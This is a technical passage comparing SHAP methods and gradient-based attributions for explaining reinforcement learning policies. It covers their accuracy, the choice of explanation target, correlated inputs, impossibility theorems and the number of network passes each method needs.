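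The linear model can fit the policy poorly and still give the exact Shapley values as its coefficients, because the weights are chosen to produce them. For the compressor at 5 bar, the coefficients are 45 for pressure, 5 for demand and 0 for oil temperature. The model predicts a speed of 95 when only the pressure is known, but the true value is 100, and it is off by 5 points on four of the six partial coalitions. Errors in the Shapley values come from leaving out coalitions and from using too little background data.

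An older approach samples random feature orders and estimates each feature's contribution separately. Lundberg and Lee compared it with KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model, because each run helps estimate every feature's score. They also tested LIME, which fits the same kind of linear model but with weights that its inventors chose by intuition. LIME's scores could differ significantly from the Shapley values.

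KernelSHAP uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, so the policy need not be differentiable. Each explanation takes K × N forward passes, where K is the number of coalitions and N is the number of background observations. In one test, Chen and colleagues used 2,000 coalitions and 20 background observations, or 40,000 passes per explanation. The estimates also vary from run to run because the coalitions are sampled at random.

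### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by making use of the network's layers. It builds on DeepLIFT, and for one background observation b it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on x and on b, and store the value of every unit for both.
2. For each nonlinear unit, divide the change in its output between b and x by the change in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier.
3. Work back from the output to the features as in backpropagation, but use the multipliers in place of derivatives.
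4. Multiply the result for each feature by xᵢ − bᵢ.

The whole procedure is then repeated for the other background observations, and the scores averaged.

The compressor's rule works like a tiny network that computes a weighted sum and then caps it. When pressure falls from 7 to 5 bar and demand rises from 10 to 12, the sum rises from 50 to 140, with 80 points from pressure and 10 from demand. The cap limits the rise in speed to 50 points, so DeepSHAP multiplies each contribution by 50/90. This gives pressure 44.4 points and demand 5.6, compared with exact Shapley values of 45 and 5.

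The small error arises because DeepSHAP explains the cap on its own and then divides its effect in proportion to the inputs, regardless of the order in which the readings arrive. Chen and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. It is fast and keeps the total correct, but it is exact only for simple networks, such as fully linear ones. The RevealCancel rule instead separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down, and averages over the two orders in which these groups can act. In a test with a single ReLU unit and four inputs, a modified version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale.

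The original version of DeepSHAP used the average observation as its only baseline. Chen and colleagues proved that the exact SHAP values for a background set are the average of the exact values for each observation in it. This justifies averaging DeepSHAP estimates over the background observations, but each estimate still has some error. They also found that a black baseline gave low scores to the dark parts of photographs, and that using 1,000 random photographs as the background corrected this.

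### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, uses ordinary derivatives. It picks a background observation b at random and a random point on the straight line from b to x, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between x and b. The score is the average over many such draws:

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at b + t(x − b) and t drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

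Expected gradients reduce to integrated gradients when there is only one background observation, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) points out. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that expected gradients keep the axioms of integrated gradients, including completeness, so the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the background. With a finite number of draws, the sum only approximates this difference.

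For the compressor at 5 bar, the motor reaches full speed 5/9 of the way along the line, and the gradient is zero from there on. This gives attributions of 44.4 for pressure and 5.6 for demand, the same as DeepSHAP. The two methods agree here because the example has only one nonlinear unit.

Averaging gradients along a straight line gives the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists developed for sharing costs. Chen and colleagues stress that it is fundamentally different from the Shapley value that SHAP estimates, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose three men win a prize equal to the best of their scores, which are 5, 4 and 0. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. But the top scorer is ahead at every point on the line from zero to these scores, so the gradient method gives him all 5. Lundberg and Lee put this problem to 52 people and found that their answers agreed much better with SHAP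 than with LIME or the original DeepLIFT. This result supports SHAP's plausibility but is weak evidence of its faithfulness to a neural network. DeepSHAP treats the maximum as a separate unit and computes its Shapley values exactly, which helps with networks that use max pooling.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ when a function multiplies features together. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that integrated gradients divide each interaction term in proportion to the powers of its features. With a baseline of zero, both methods split the product x₁x₂ equally. For x₁²x₂, integrated gradients give two thirds of the credit to x₁ and one third to x₂, while Shapley values still divide it equally because the term is zero if either feature is zero.

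### Overlapping families

The table compares the three methods for one output, where K is the number of sampled coalitions, N the number of background observations and S the number of random draws. The last column gives the scores for the compressor at 5 bar. These scores use typical conditions as the only background observation, and KernelSHAP includes all coalitions.

| Method | Passes | Main simplification | Pressure, demand |
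|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | K × N forward | samples coalitions and treats features as independent | 45, 5 |
| DeepSHAP | N + 1 forward, N backward | explains each nonlinear unit separately | 44.4, 5.6 |
| GradientSHAP | S forward, S backward | replaces coalitions with straight lines | 44.4, 5.6 |

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both work backwards through the network, so gradient methods and SHAP methods overlap. GradientSHAP's algorithm is far closer to integrated gradients than to KernelSHAP. Practitioners sometimes treat the two families as interchangeable. In *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, Iriarte, Azoubel and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that raises an alarm when a port-surveillance agent's attributions change. The monitor accepts either SHAP values or integrated gradients, and they recommend integrated gradients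 for speed.

This may be harmless for a monitor, which only compares attributions from one method with earlier ones from the same method. But the distinction matters in a study of whether gradients can replace SHAP, because integrated gradients and GradientSHAP will almost certainly agree closely if the background observations resemble the baseline. That agreement is little evidence of how either method compares with exact Shapley values.

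### What reinforcement learning adds

Most SHAP research concerns models that make a single prediction, but many agents have several outputs. Engelhardt and colleagues compute a separate set of SHAP values for each dimension of the action, so their four-legged robot, with 27 readings and 8 motors, has 216 scores at each time step. KernelSHAP can compute all of them from the same forward passes and repeat only the regression for each motor, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need new backward passes. Explaining the sum of the outputs, as the compressed-air study did, avoids the extra passes, but because SHAP values are linear in the model's output, it gives only each input's total score across the outputs.

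Averaging the numbers assigned to discrete actions can give a meaningless result. If a program numbers its actions 0 for left, 1 for right and 2 for fire, the average of "left" and "fire" is "right". Beechey and colleagues therefore explain the probability of an action instead of its number. For continuous control, they explain the mean of the distribution from which the agent draws its action.

An agent's states depend on its earlier actions, so ten thousand observations from ten episodes contain long runs of similar states and carry less information than ten thousand independent observations. If training changes the policy, the agent visits different states, which changes the background data. Differences between two agents' SHAP values can therefore come from their background data as well as their networks, unless both explanations use the same data.

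Beechey and colleagues prove that if v(C) is a conditional average over the states the agent visits, each feature's contribution to an action's probability averages to exactly zero over those same states. This happens because v(C) has the same average for every coalition, so adding a feature cannot change that average. Signed averages are therefore zero even for important features and cannot summarize the whole policy. Engelhardt and colleagues average the absolute values instead.

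### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Explaining an agent also requires choosing a target, which can be its actions, the return it earns or the return it expects. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues introduced a framework for this called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), which they extended in 2025. The Shapley formula is the same for every target, but each target has its own characteristic function. In the table, s is the current state, a is the chosen action, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given the known features of s.

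| Target | Characteristic function v(C) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Σ p(s′ \| s_C) π(a \| s′) | the average probability of the action over states that match the known features |
| Outcome | expected return from s under the altered policy | the return earned if the agent acts on this averaged policy in s and on its normal policy elsewhere |
| Prediction | Σ p(s′ \| s_C) V̂(s′) | the average estimated return over states that match the known features |

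The outcome function changes the agent's actions only in the state under study, so any loss of return comes from the information missing in that state. A global version hides the same features in every state.

The self-driving car that follows road signs shows how far the scores for the three targets can differ. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. Both turns are equally good at the first junction, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Direction and distance get equal scores throughout because either one identifies the junction.

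| Target | Score of each feature, first junction | Score of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The first sign lowers the predicted return because it reveals that the destination is still far away.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a value network. The resulting scores measure how much each feature changes the predicted return, which can differ from how much the feature helps the agent succeed. Beechey and colleagues show this with a grid of four squares in two rows, where going north is always best. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. If the agent is equally likely to be in any square, the average prediction with nothing known is 8.5. Revealing that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a score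 of −0.5. But the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it can observe the row, so the row's contribution to the actual return is zero.

Hiding an input from the value network does not hide it from the policy. Each v(C) averages predictions of the return the agent would get when acting with full information, so it does not measure what the agent would do without the feature or how much return it would lose.

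The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so an accurate value function outputs zero in every position, and every square gets a SHAP value of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent must respond to those two squares or lose, and the outcome explanation gives them the highest scores.

Beechey and colleagues conclude that explanations of a value function have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. That seems to overstate what happens in practice. In their own later example with the code-breaking game Mastermind, all three explanations highlight the same features once the clues determine the code. A safer conclusion is that the explanations can agree, but we cannot tell from a value network's scores whether they do. The scores are still useful for finding out, for instance, why the network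 predicts a poor return.

Deep Q-networks have the same problem, because a single Q-value is also a prediction. As with gradients, the remedy is to subtract the scores for one action from those for another. Shapley values are linear in the function being explained, so the results are the Shapley values for the difference between the two Q-values.

Explaining the policy itself avoids confusing behaviour with prediction, but does not show which features improve performance. In another of the 2023 grids, the horizontal position contributes more than the vertical position to the probability of the best move. But both contribute equally to the return, because knowing only the horizontal position also makes the worst move more likely. In a taxi game, the destination contributes negatively to the return, because knowing it without the passenger's location makes the agent more likely to drive off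 before picking anyone up.

The taxi game also shows how easily people can explain an incorrect Shapley value. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained in detail why the taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal one. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They attribute the mistaken interpretation to looking at only a few coalitions, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them.

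Outcome explanations are the hardest to compute. They require estimating, for each coalition of inputs, the return that the agent would earn with the other inputs hidden, typically by running the agent in its environment or a simulator. Engelhardt and colleagues considered explaining the return of an episode but left it for future work because of the computing time. Beechey and Şimşek train additional networks to approximate all three kinds of explanation. Gradient saliency cannot replace these estimates, because a backward pass through a value network does not measure how much return the agent would lose if it could not observe a feature.

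## When gradients and SHAP agree, and when they differ

In the compressor example at 6.5 bar, the slopes are −40 for pressure and 5 for demand. Pressure is 0.5 bar below its typical value, and demand is 2 m³/min above. Multiplying each slope by the reading's difference from its typical value gives 20 and 10, the same as the SHAP values. At 5 bar, the same calculation gives 0 for both readings, while SHAP gives 45 and 5. The results match only while the controller's rule is linear, which it is until the motor reaches full speed.

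### Linear policies

Take any linear output, f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose that SHAP fills in unknown features from background data without regard to the known ones. Averaging a linear function over the background gives the same result as inserting the background mean b̄ᵢ of each unknown feature. The value of a coalition C is therefore

v(C) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ (over features in C) + Σ wᵢb̄ᵢ (over all other features).

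When feature i joins, wᵢb̄ᵢ changes to wᵢxᵢ and every other term stays the same. The feature adds the same amount in every order, so that amount is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − b̄ᵢ) = ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − b̄ᵢ).

For a linear policy, one backward pass and the background mean are enough to compute SHAP values exactly. This holds even when the features are correlated in the data, provided that SHAP fills in missing features without accounting for the correlation.

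The gradient and SHAP can rank features differently, even for a linear function. Let f = 10x₁ + x₂, with a current state of (0.5, 1) and a background mean of (0.5, 0). The gradient is (10, 1), but the SHAP values are (0, 1). The output is 6 and its background average is 5. The difference comes entirely from x₂, because x₁ equals its background mean. Yet raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise the output by 1, ten times as much as the same change in x₂. The SHAP values therefore explain why the output is higher than usual, while the gradient shows which sensor error would disturb it most. Input × Gradient gives (5, 1), because it compares the state with zero instead of the background mean.

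Averaging over many states removes much of this disagreement. For a linear policy, the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature is |wᵢ| times the feature's mean absolute deviation, while the gradient for a standardised feature has size |wᵢ|σᵢ. The mean absolute deviation of a normal distribution is about 0.8σ, so the two rankings match if all the features are roughly normal. An alarm flag that is on 1 per cent of the time has a mean absolute deviation of only 0.2σ, so SHAP can rank it lower than the standardised gradient does.

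Some deep policies are nearly linear over the range that matters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers attribution methods that are complete, are linear in the model and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions when they use a single baseline. For a smooth function, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the function's maximum curvature, and L measures how strongly the method's scores change when the function changes.

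The curvature M is zero for a linear function, which recovers the result above. The bound is less useful for a real network because it grows with the number of features, and because a ReLU network has sharp corners where the curvature is not defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but M grows as the smoothed network gets closer to the original. The theorem helps explain why methods agree on gently curved functions, but it can't guarantee agreement for a particular policy.

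One way to check the one-pass scores is to add up the gradient times the difference for all features and compare the total with f(x) minus the average background output, the total that SHAP values must have. If the totals differ, the scores are not the SHAP values. The scores can still be wrong when the totals match, because errors in different features can cancel. Laberge (2024) uses agreement between methods in a similar way, arguing that when all of them agree, they give the explanation of an additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features.

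SHAP and integrated gradients agree on additive functions. Both assign each feature the change in its own term between the baseline and the current state. They can differ only when features interact, but the plain gradient can differ from both even on a function of one variable.

### Two nonlinear cases

The table adds two functions with interactions to the linear example. For both, the state is (1, 1), and (0, 0) is the baseline and the only background observation.

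| Output | Gradient | Gradient × difference | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ + x₂, as above | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₁x₂² | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) could describe a machine that stops if either of two alarms is on. With both on, the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the gradient is zero. In SHAP, whichever alarm is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each alarm half. Integrated gradients follow the line (t, t) from the baseline to the state. The gradient is (1, 1) for the first half of the line and zero for the rest, so each alarm again gets half.

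As with the compressor at full speed, the zeros are correct for small changes but do not mean that the controller ignores its alarms. Here, even switching one alarm off has no effect.

For x₁x₂², the derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, which equal 1 and 2 at (1, 1). Along the line they are t² and 2t², which average 1/3 and 2/3. SHAP splits the credit equally, as it did for x₁²x₂.

Raising x₂ by 1 per cent raises the output by about 2 per cent, twice the effect of the same change in x₁, so x₂ is the better feature to adjust. But the output would be zero if either feature were zero, so splitting the credit equally between them seems a fair way to explain why the output is 1. Integrated gradients rank the features in the same order as the gradient.

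This happens because, if multiplying all inputs by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal Input × Gradient divided by k. Here k is 3. For a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer), k is 1, so averaging gradients along the line gives the same scores as a single backward pass.

### Inputs that move together

The result for linear policies depends on SHAP ignoring correlations when it fills in unknown features. Scores computed this way are called marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values instead average only over observations that match the known features. Causal Shapley values treat a known feature as if someone had set it by hand, which changes its effects but not its causes.

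Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 on average but 1 now. The table gives the scores for three policies, assuming for the last column that x₁ causes x₂.

| Output | Gradient | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ | (6, −5) | (6, −5) | (1/2, 1/2) | (3.5, −2.5) |

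The first policy depends only on x₁, and both the gradient and marginal SHAP give x₁ all the credit. Conditional SHAP splits the credit between x₁ and x₂, because knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1.

All three policies act identically as long as the two readings agree, and they have the same conditional SHAP values. But if the second sensor fails and reads 0, the third policy's output jumps from 1 to 6. The large opposing scores from the gradient and marginal SHAP are a clue to this weakness, which can't be detected from the conditional values.

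Researchers disagree about which values are right. The main argument for marginal values is that a feature the model never uses should score zero. Beechey and colleagues credit this argument to Janzing and colleagues and to Sundararajan and Najmi. The main argument against marginal values is that calculating them involves impossible observations, here x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) lists such observations among SHAP's limitations.

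Beechey and colleagues, who mainly use conditional values, prove that the averaged policy's action probabilities are closer to the original's, in mean squared error, than those of any other policy that uses only the known features. This is a good reason to use conditional values to predict an agent's normal behaviour from partial information, but a weaker reason to use them to find out which sensor the network reads.

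The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP matters for the Pong agents that copied their opponent. The ball's height and the opponent's height were almost perfectly correlated, so conditional SHAP would credit the ball even if the network ignored it. Marginal SHAP could separate the two, but only by running the network on screens unlike any it had encountered. Which to use seems to depend on whether the user cares about what happens when the correlation breaks. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* treats the question as unsettled and proposes several new characteristic functions, along with properties they should have.

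Correlated inputs also make explanations less stable when an agent is retrained. The three policies in the table would earn the same return, so two training runs could produce different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared causal and marginal SHAP on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the shoulder, elbow and wrist and open or close the gripper. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so they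 affect the two distances.

The researchers recorded 15 test episodes and explained three moments from them, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. KernelSHAP, which gives marginal values, generally gave more credit to the distances. During the pull, the distances made up more than half of the total score for the shoulder, elbow and gripper commands. Causal SHAP generally shifted credit to the joint angles. The second row of the earlier table shows the same effect: the policy reads only x₂, but x₁ gets half the credit because it causes x₂.

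Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, since an arm can hardly control its joints without knowing where they are. But during the grasp, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall, which they found curious because the lever's position should matter a great deal. They suspect that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the causal order. The software also required them to place the target angle in that order, even though the target angle neither causes nor depends on any other input.

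The study evaluated plausibility but did not test faithfulness or compute gradients. Like marginal SHAP, a gradient measures only an input's direct effect on the network, so it could not replace causal SHAP for an engineer who also wants to include how the joints affect the distances.

### What a score reveals about nearby behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for this. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, where "linear" means that a feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own function. The proof covers marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP, for which they expect a similar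 result.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, and has only the feature's score to go on. The theorem states that no rule for interpreting the score can guarantee better results than guessing. More precisely, the rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity (its rates of correct "yes" and "no" answers) add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem needs two assumptions:

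- The background data include values of the feature that are more than δ away from the current one.
- The set of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way within δ and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

A function of one feature shows how the proof works. Let the state be 1 and the baseline 0. The function falls in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to −0.2 at 0.8, then equals x − 1 between 0.8 and 1.2. The function and its negative are both zero at the baseline and at the state, so SHAP and integrated gradients give both a score of 0, but their gradients at the state are 1 and −1. Changing the function further from the state can produce any other score without affecting its behaviour near the state.

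Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can show whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. However, in their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the function. A single size works for a whole class of networks only if there is a limit on how quickly their gradients can change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained policy may be much better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case, the function ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of draws. The proof assumes that the background mean is zero, although the statement of the result omits this. If every background observation were at 0.9 instead, the signs would differ for only about 1 per cent of draws, because a background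 close to the current state makes SHAP behave more like a gradient.

They then tested classifiers and one regression network on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time up and down by 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the direction of the output's change and its sensitivity to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

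SHAP did poorly on direction partly because the test took a high positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. On a linear model the score is w(x − b̄), which has the opposite sign to the slope w when the reading x is below the average b̄. The compressor's pressure, for example, has a score of +20 and a slope of −40. If readings are spread evenly around their mean, this test does no better than chance even on a linear model. Dividing each score by x − b̄ would give the exact slope.

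This may also explain why integrated gradients usually did worse with a baseline at each feature's mean than at its minimum, where the feature's value minus the baseline cannot be negative. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because practitioners interpret scores this way, so the result is a fair warning about doing so, but it is weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction. This does not affect the theorem, which covers every way of using the score.

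Later papers have mostly extended the argument. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced it. A gradient is therefore uninformative if the function could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the function could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the function's slope and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP does when the trees are known to be shallow. A developer could also make a gradient informative by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the state.

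One of their examples, which favours SHAP, is a function that stays within a small distance ε of a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at a point depends on the ripple there and may be unrelated to the overall trend. Marginal SHAP is much less affected, because the ripples change each coalition's value by less than ε and therefore each SHAP value by less than 2ε. For a policy with a rough surface, SHAP may therefore describe the trend better, though it takes more computation. The gradient still correctly describes the response to an extremely small change.

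*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features. It argues that individual scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. For the machine with two alarms, one score of 1 for the pair would avoid dividing credit between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They consider ten features that may each move by 5 per cent. If the function is not too steep, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90 per cent probability, whether the features together can change an output by more than 1 per cent. A single feature needs fewer than a dozen runs. When the user already knows which change matters, one run is enough. For the compressor, extrapolating from the slope at 6.5 bar gives a speed of 120 per cent at 5.5 bar, but running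 the controller with a reading of 5.5 bar gives the correct speed of 100 per cent.

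## What each method costs

A simple way to compare how much computation the methods need is to count how many times each runs the network to explain one state. Elapsed time is harder to predict because it also depends on the hardware, software and settings.

### Passes for one explained state

Two simulated agents from the study by Engelhardt and colleagues serve as examples. The lunar lander has 8 inputs and 2 outputs, which control its engines. Ant, a four-legged robot, has 27 inputs and 8 outputs, one for each motor. A plain gradient needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output, so it takes 3 passes for the lander and 9 for Ant.

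The number of forward passes KernelSHAP needs is about the number of coalitions times the number of background observations. KernelSHAP can evaluate all 256 coalitions of the lander's 8 inputs, but it has to sample from the 134 million coalitions of Ant's inputs. Engelhardt and colleagues do not report how many coalitions they used. The table assumes 2,000 for Ant, the number Chen and colleagues used in the test described earlier. All the counts are calculated rather than measured.

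| Method | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 2 backward | 1 forward, 8 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 100 backward | 50 forward, 400 backward |
| DeepSHAP, 5 background observations | 6 forward, 10 backward | 6 forward, 40 backward |
| KernelSHAP, 5 background observations | 1,280 forward | 10,000 forward |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 background observations | 256,000 forward | 2,000,000 forward |

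With 5 background observations, KernelSHAP needs about 400 times as many passes as the plain gradient for the lander and about 1,100 times as many for Ant. With 1,000 background observations, the ratios are about 85,000 for the lander and 220,000 for Ant.

### Why elapsed time differs less

A graphics processor can run a network on many observations at once if they are stacked as the rows of a matrix, called a batch. Each call has a fixed overhead, and a small control network processing a single observation leaves most of the hardware idle, so a batch of 1,000 may take little longer than a batch of one. KernelSHAP benefits from batching because none of its passes depends on the result of another.

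Suppose that a processor takes 1 millisecond to run a forward or backward pass on any batch of up to 1,000 observations. KernelSHAP then needs 10 batches, or 10 milliseconds, to explain one state of Ant with 5 background observations. The gradient takes 2 milliseconds, one for the forward pass and one for a batch of 8 backward passes. KernelSHAP therefore takes 5 times as long as the gradient, although it uses 1,100 times as many passes.

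The difference in running time between the two methods widens again when they explain many states. For 1,000 states, the gradient needs 1 forward batch and 8 backward batches, which take 9 milliseconds. KernelSHAP needs 10 million passes, which take 10 seconds, or about 1,100 times as long. Batching therefore helps KernelSHAP more when it explains one decision at a time than when it summarises a whole policy. Batching also does little to reduce the total arithmetic, which matters on a battery-powered robot or a rented server.

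### How much background data KernelSHAP needs

The easiest way to change how much computation KernelSHAP needs is to change the number of background observations. Engelhardt and colleagues measured the effect of this number on the lander and on five walking or swimming robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained the agents with TD3 or TQC, two algorithms for continuous control, and explained a fixed set of 1,000 states for each agent. They ran KernelSHAP with 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 background observations, sampled at random or produced by k-means clustering, and repeated every run five times.

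The error is the root mean squared difference from the reference scores, which used 1,000 background observations, over all features and outputs. The scores for each output are first divided by that output's standard deviation, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the typical variation in a motor command.

The errors fell roughly as a power of N, the number of background observations. For example, the fitted error for Ant is 0.23 × N^−0.44 with random sampling and 0.12 × N^−0.43 with clustering. The errors in the table were calculated from the fitted formulas with N = 5.

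| Agent | Inputs, outputs | Error, 5 sampled | Error, 5 clusters | Power of N, sampled | Power of N, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8, 2 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.53 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8, 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.97 |
| Hopper | 11, 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| Walker2d | 17, 6 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.47 | −0.64 |
| HalfCheetah | 17, 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Ant | 27, 8 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.44 | −0.43 |

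With random sampling, the powers are all close to −0.5, as expected for an average of independent observations, so halving the error takes about four times as many observations. Clustering was more accurate for every agent, which Engelhardt and colleagues attribute to the cluster centres being more representative of the data. By the fitted formulas, 5 cluster centres are as accurate as about 12 random observations for the lander and about 21 for Ant. For Ant, however, the error falls no faster with clustering than with sampling, so the advantage of clustering does not grow as more observations are used. Clustering took at most tens of seconds, while KernelSHAP could take hours.

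The researchers judged a set of background data large enough if its error was substantially smaller than the standard deviation of the SHAP values themselves. Sets of 5 or more observations met this criterion. They were surprised that so few were enough for agents with many inputs.

The linear policies from the previous section suggest a reason. For a linear policy, a feature's SHAP value is wᵢ(xᵢ − b̄ᵢ), so background data affect it only through the feature's mean b̄ᵢ. The error depends on how well the sample estimates that mean, regardless of how many other features there are. If the feature has standard deviation σ, its SHAP values have a standard deviation of |wᵢ|σ, and N random observations give a typical error of |wᵢ|σ/√N. The error is therefore 100 per cent of the SHAP values' standard deviation with one observation, 45 per cent with 5 and 10 per cent with 100. The pattern was similar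 in the experiment, where only the scores from a single background observation stood out in plots against the features.

An error of 45 per cent is tolerable for finding the features with the largest effects, but too large for comparing two features with similar scores. In the linear case, the error shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. A plot of the scores therefore keeps its shape, which may be why the plots looked so alike, but scores near zero can have the wrong sign, and averaging over more states does not correct this. Five cluster centres therefore seem adequate for a first look at a policy, but an engineer who needs the sign of a small score should use more. The experiment measured only the effect of the background set's size, not how far the reference scores were from exact Shapley values.

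The process times do not closely match the pass counts. From the smallest background set to the largest, the number of passes rises a thousandfold, but the time for Ant rises only about threefold. For 1,000 explained states, the plotted times are on the order of 0.01 to 0.1 hours for the lander and Swimmer, and roughly 2 to 6 hours for Ant, or about 7 to 22 seconds per state. Process time usually adds up the work of all processor cores, so the researchers may have waited less than this.

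Some of the difference probably comes from batching. The rest presumably comes from work that does not depend on the background set's size, such as choosing coalitions and fitting the linear model for each motor. Reducing the background set from 1,000 observations to 5 removes 99.5 per cent of the passes, but for Ant it probably cuts the time by no more than about two thirds. Sampling fewer coalitions might save more time, though the experiment did not vary their number.

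### Pixels

A stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 features, about a thousand times as many as Ant, but a plain gradient still takes two passes for one output. KernelSHAP estimates one coefficient per pixel, and its linear fit needs about as many coalitions as coefficients. With 5 background observations, that is at least 141,000 forward passes for one frame stack, and estimates from so few coalitions would be very noisy. A standard way to solve the fit also requires a 28,224 by 28,224 table, which holds nearly 800 million numbers.

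Treating blocks of pixels as single features makes the calculation feasible. If each feature is a block of 12 by 12 pixels across all four frames, the screen has 49 features, and 2,000 coalitions with 5 background observations take 10,000 passes, the same as for Ant. But the scores are less detailed. If the ball is next to a brick, one score may cover both, and because each block spans all four frames, the scores cannot separate the ball's position from its motion.

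The number of network passes that DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP require does not grow with the number of pixels, so researchers who want SHAP scores for individual pixels usually need one of these approximations.

### When a SHAP method is faster than a gradient method

A timing comparison from medical imaging, not reinforcement learning, shows how much a method's settings affect its running time. In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate a person's age from a brain scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points, or about 2.1 million features. They timed seven attribution methods on 370 scans, first on a GPU and then on CPUs. The table gives the results for four of them.

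| Method | Gradient evaluations per scan | Graphics processor, 370 scans | Ordinary processors, one scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 17 s | 0.26 s |
| Input × Gradient | 1 | 8 s | 0.17 s |
| GradientSHAP | 5 | 29 s | 0.65 s |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 4 min 31 s | 7.80 s |

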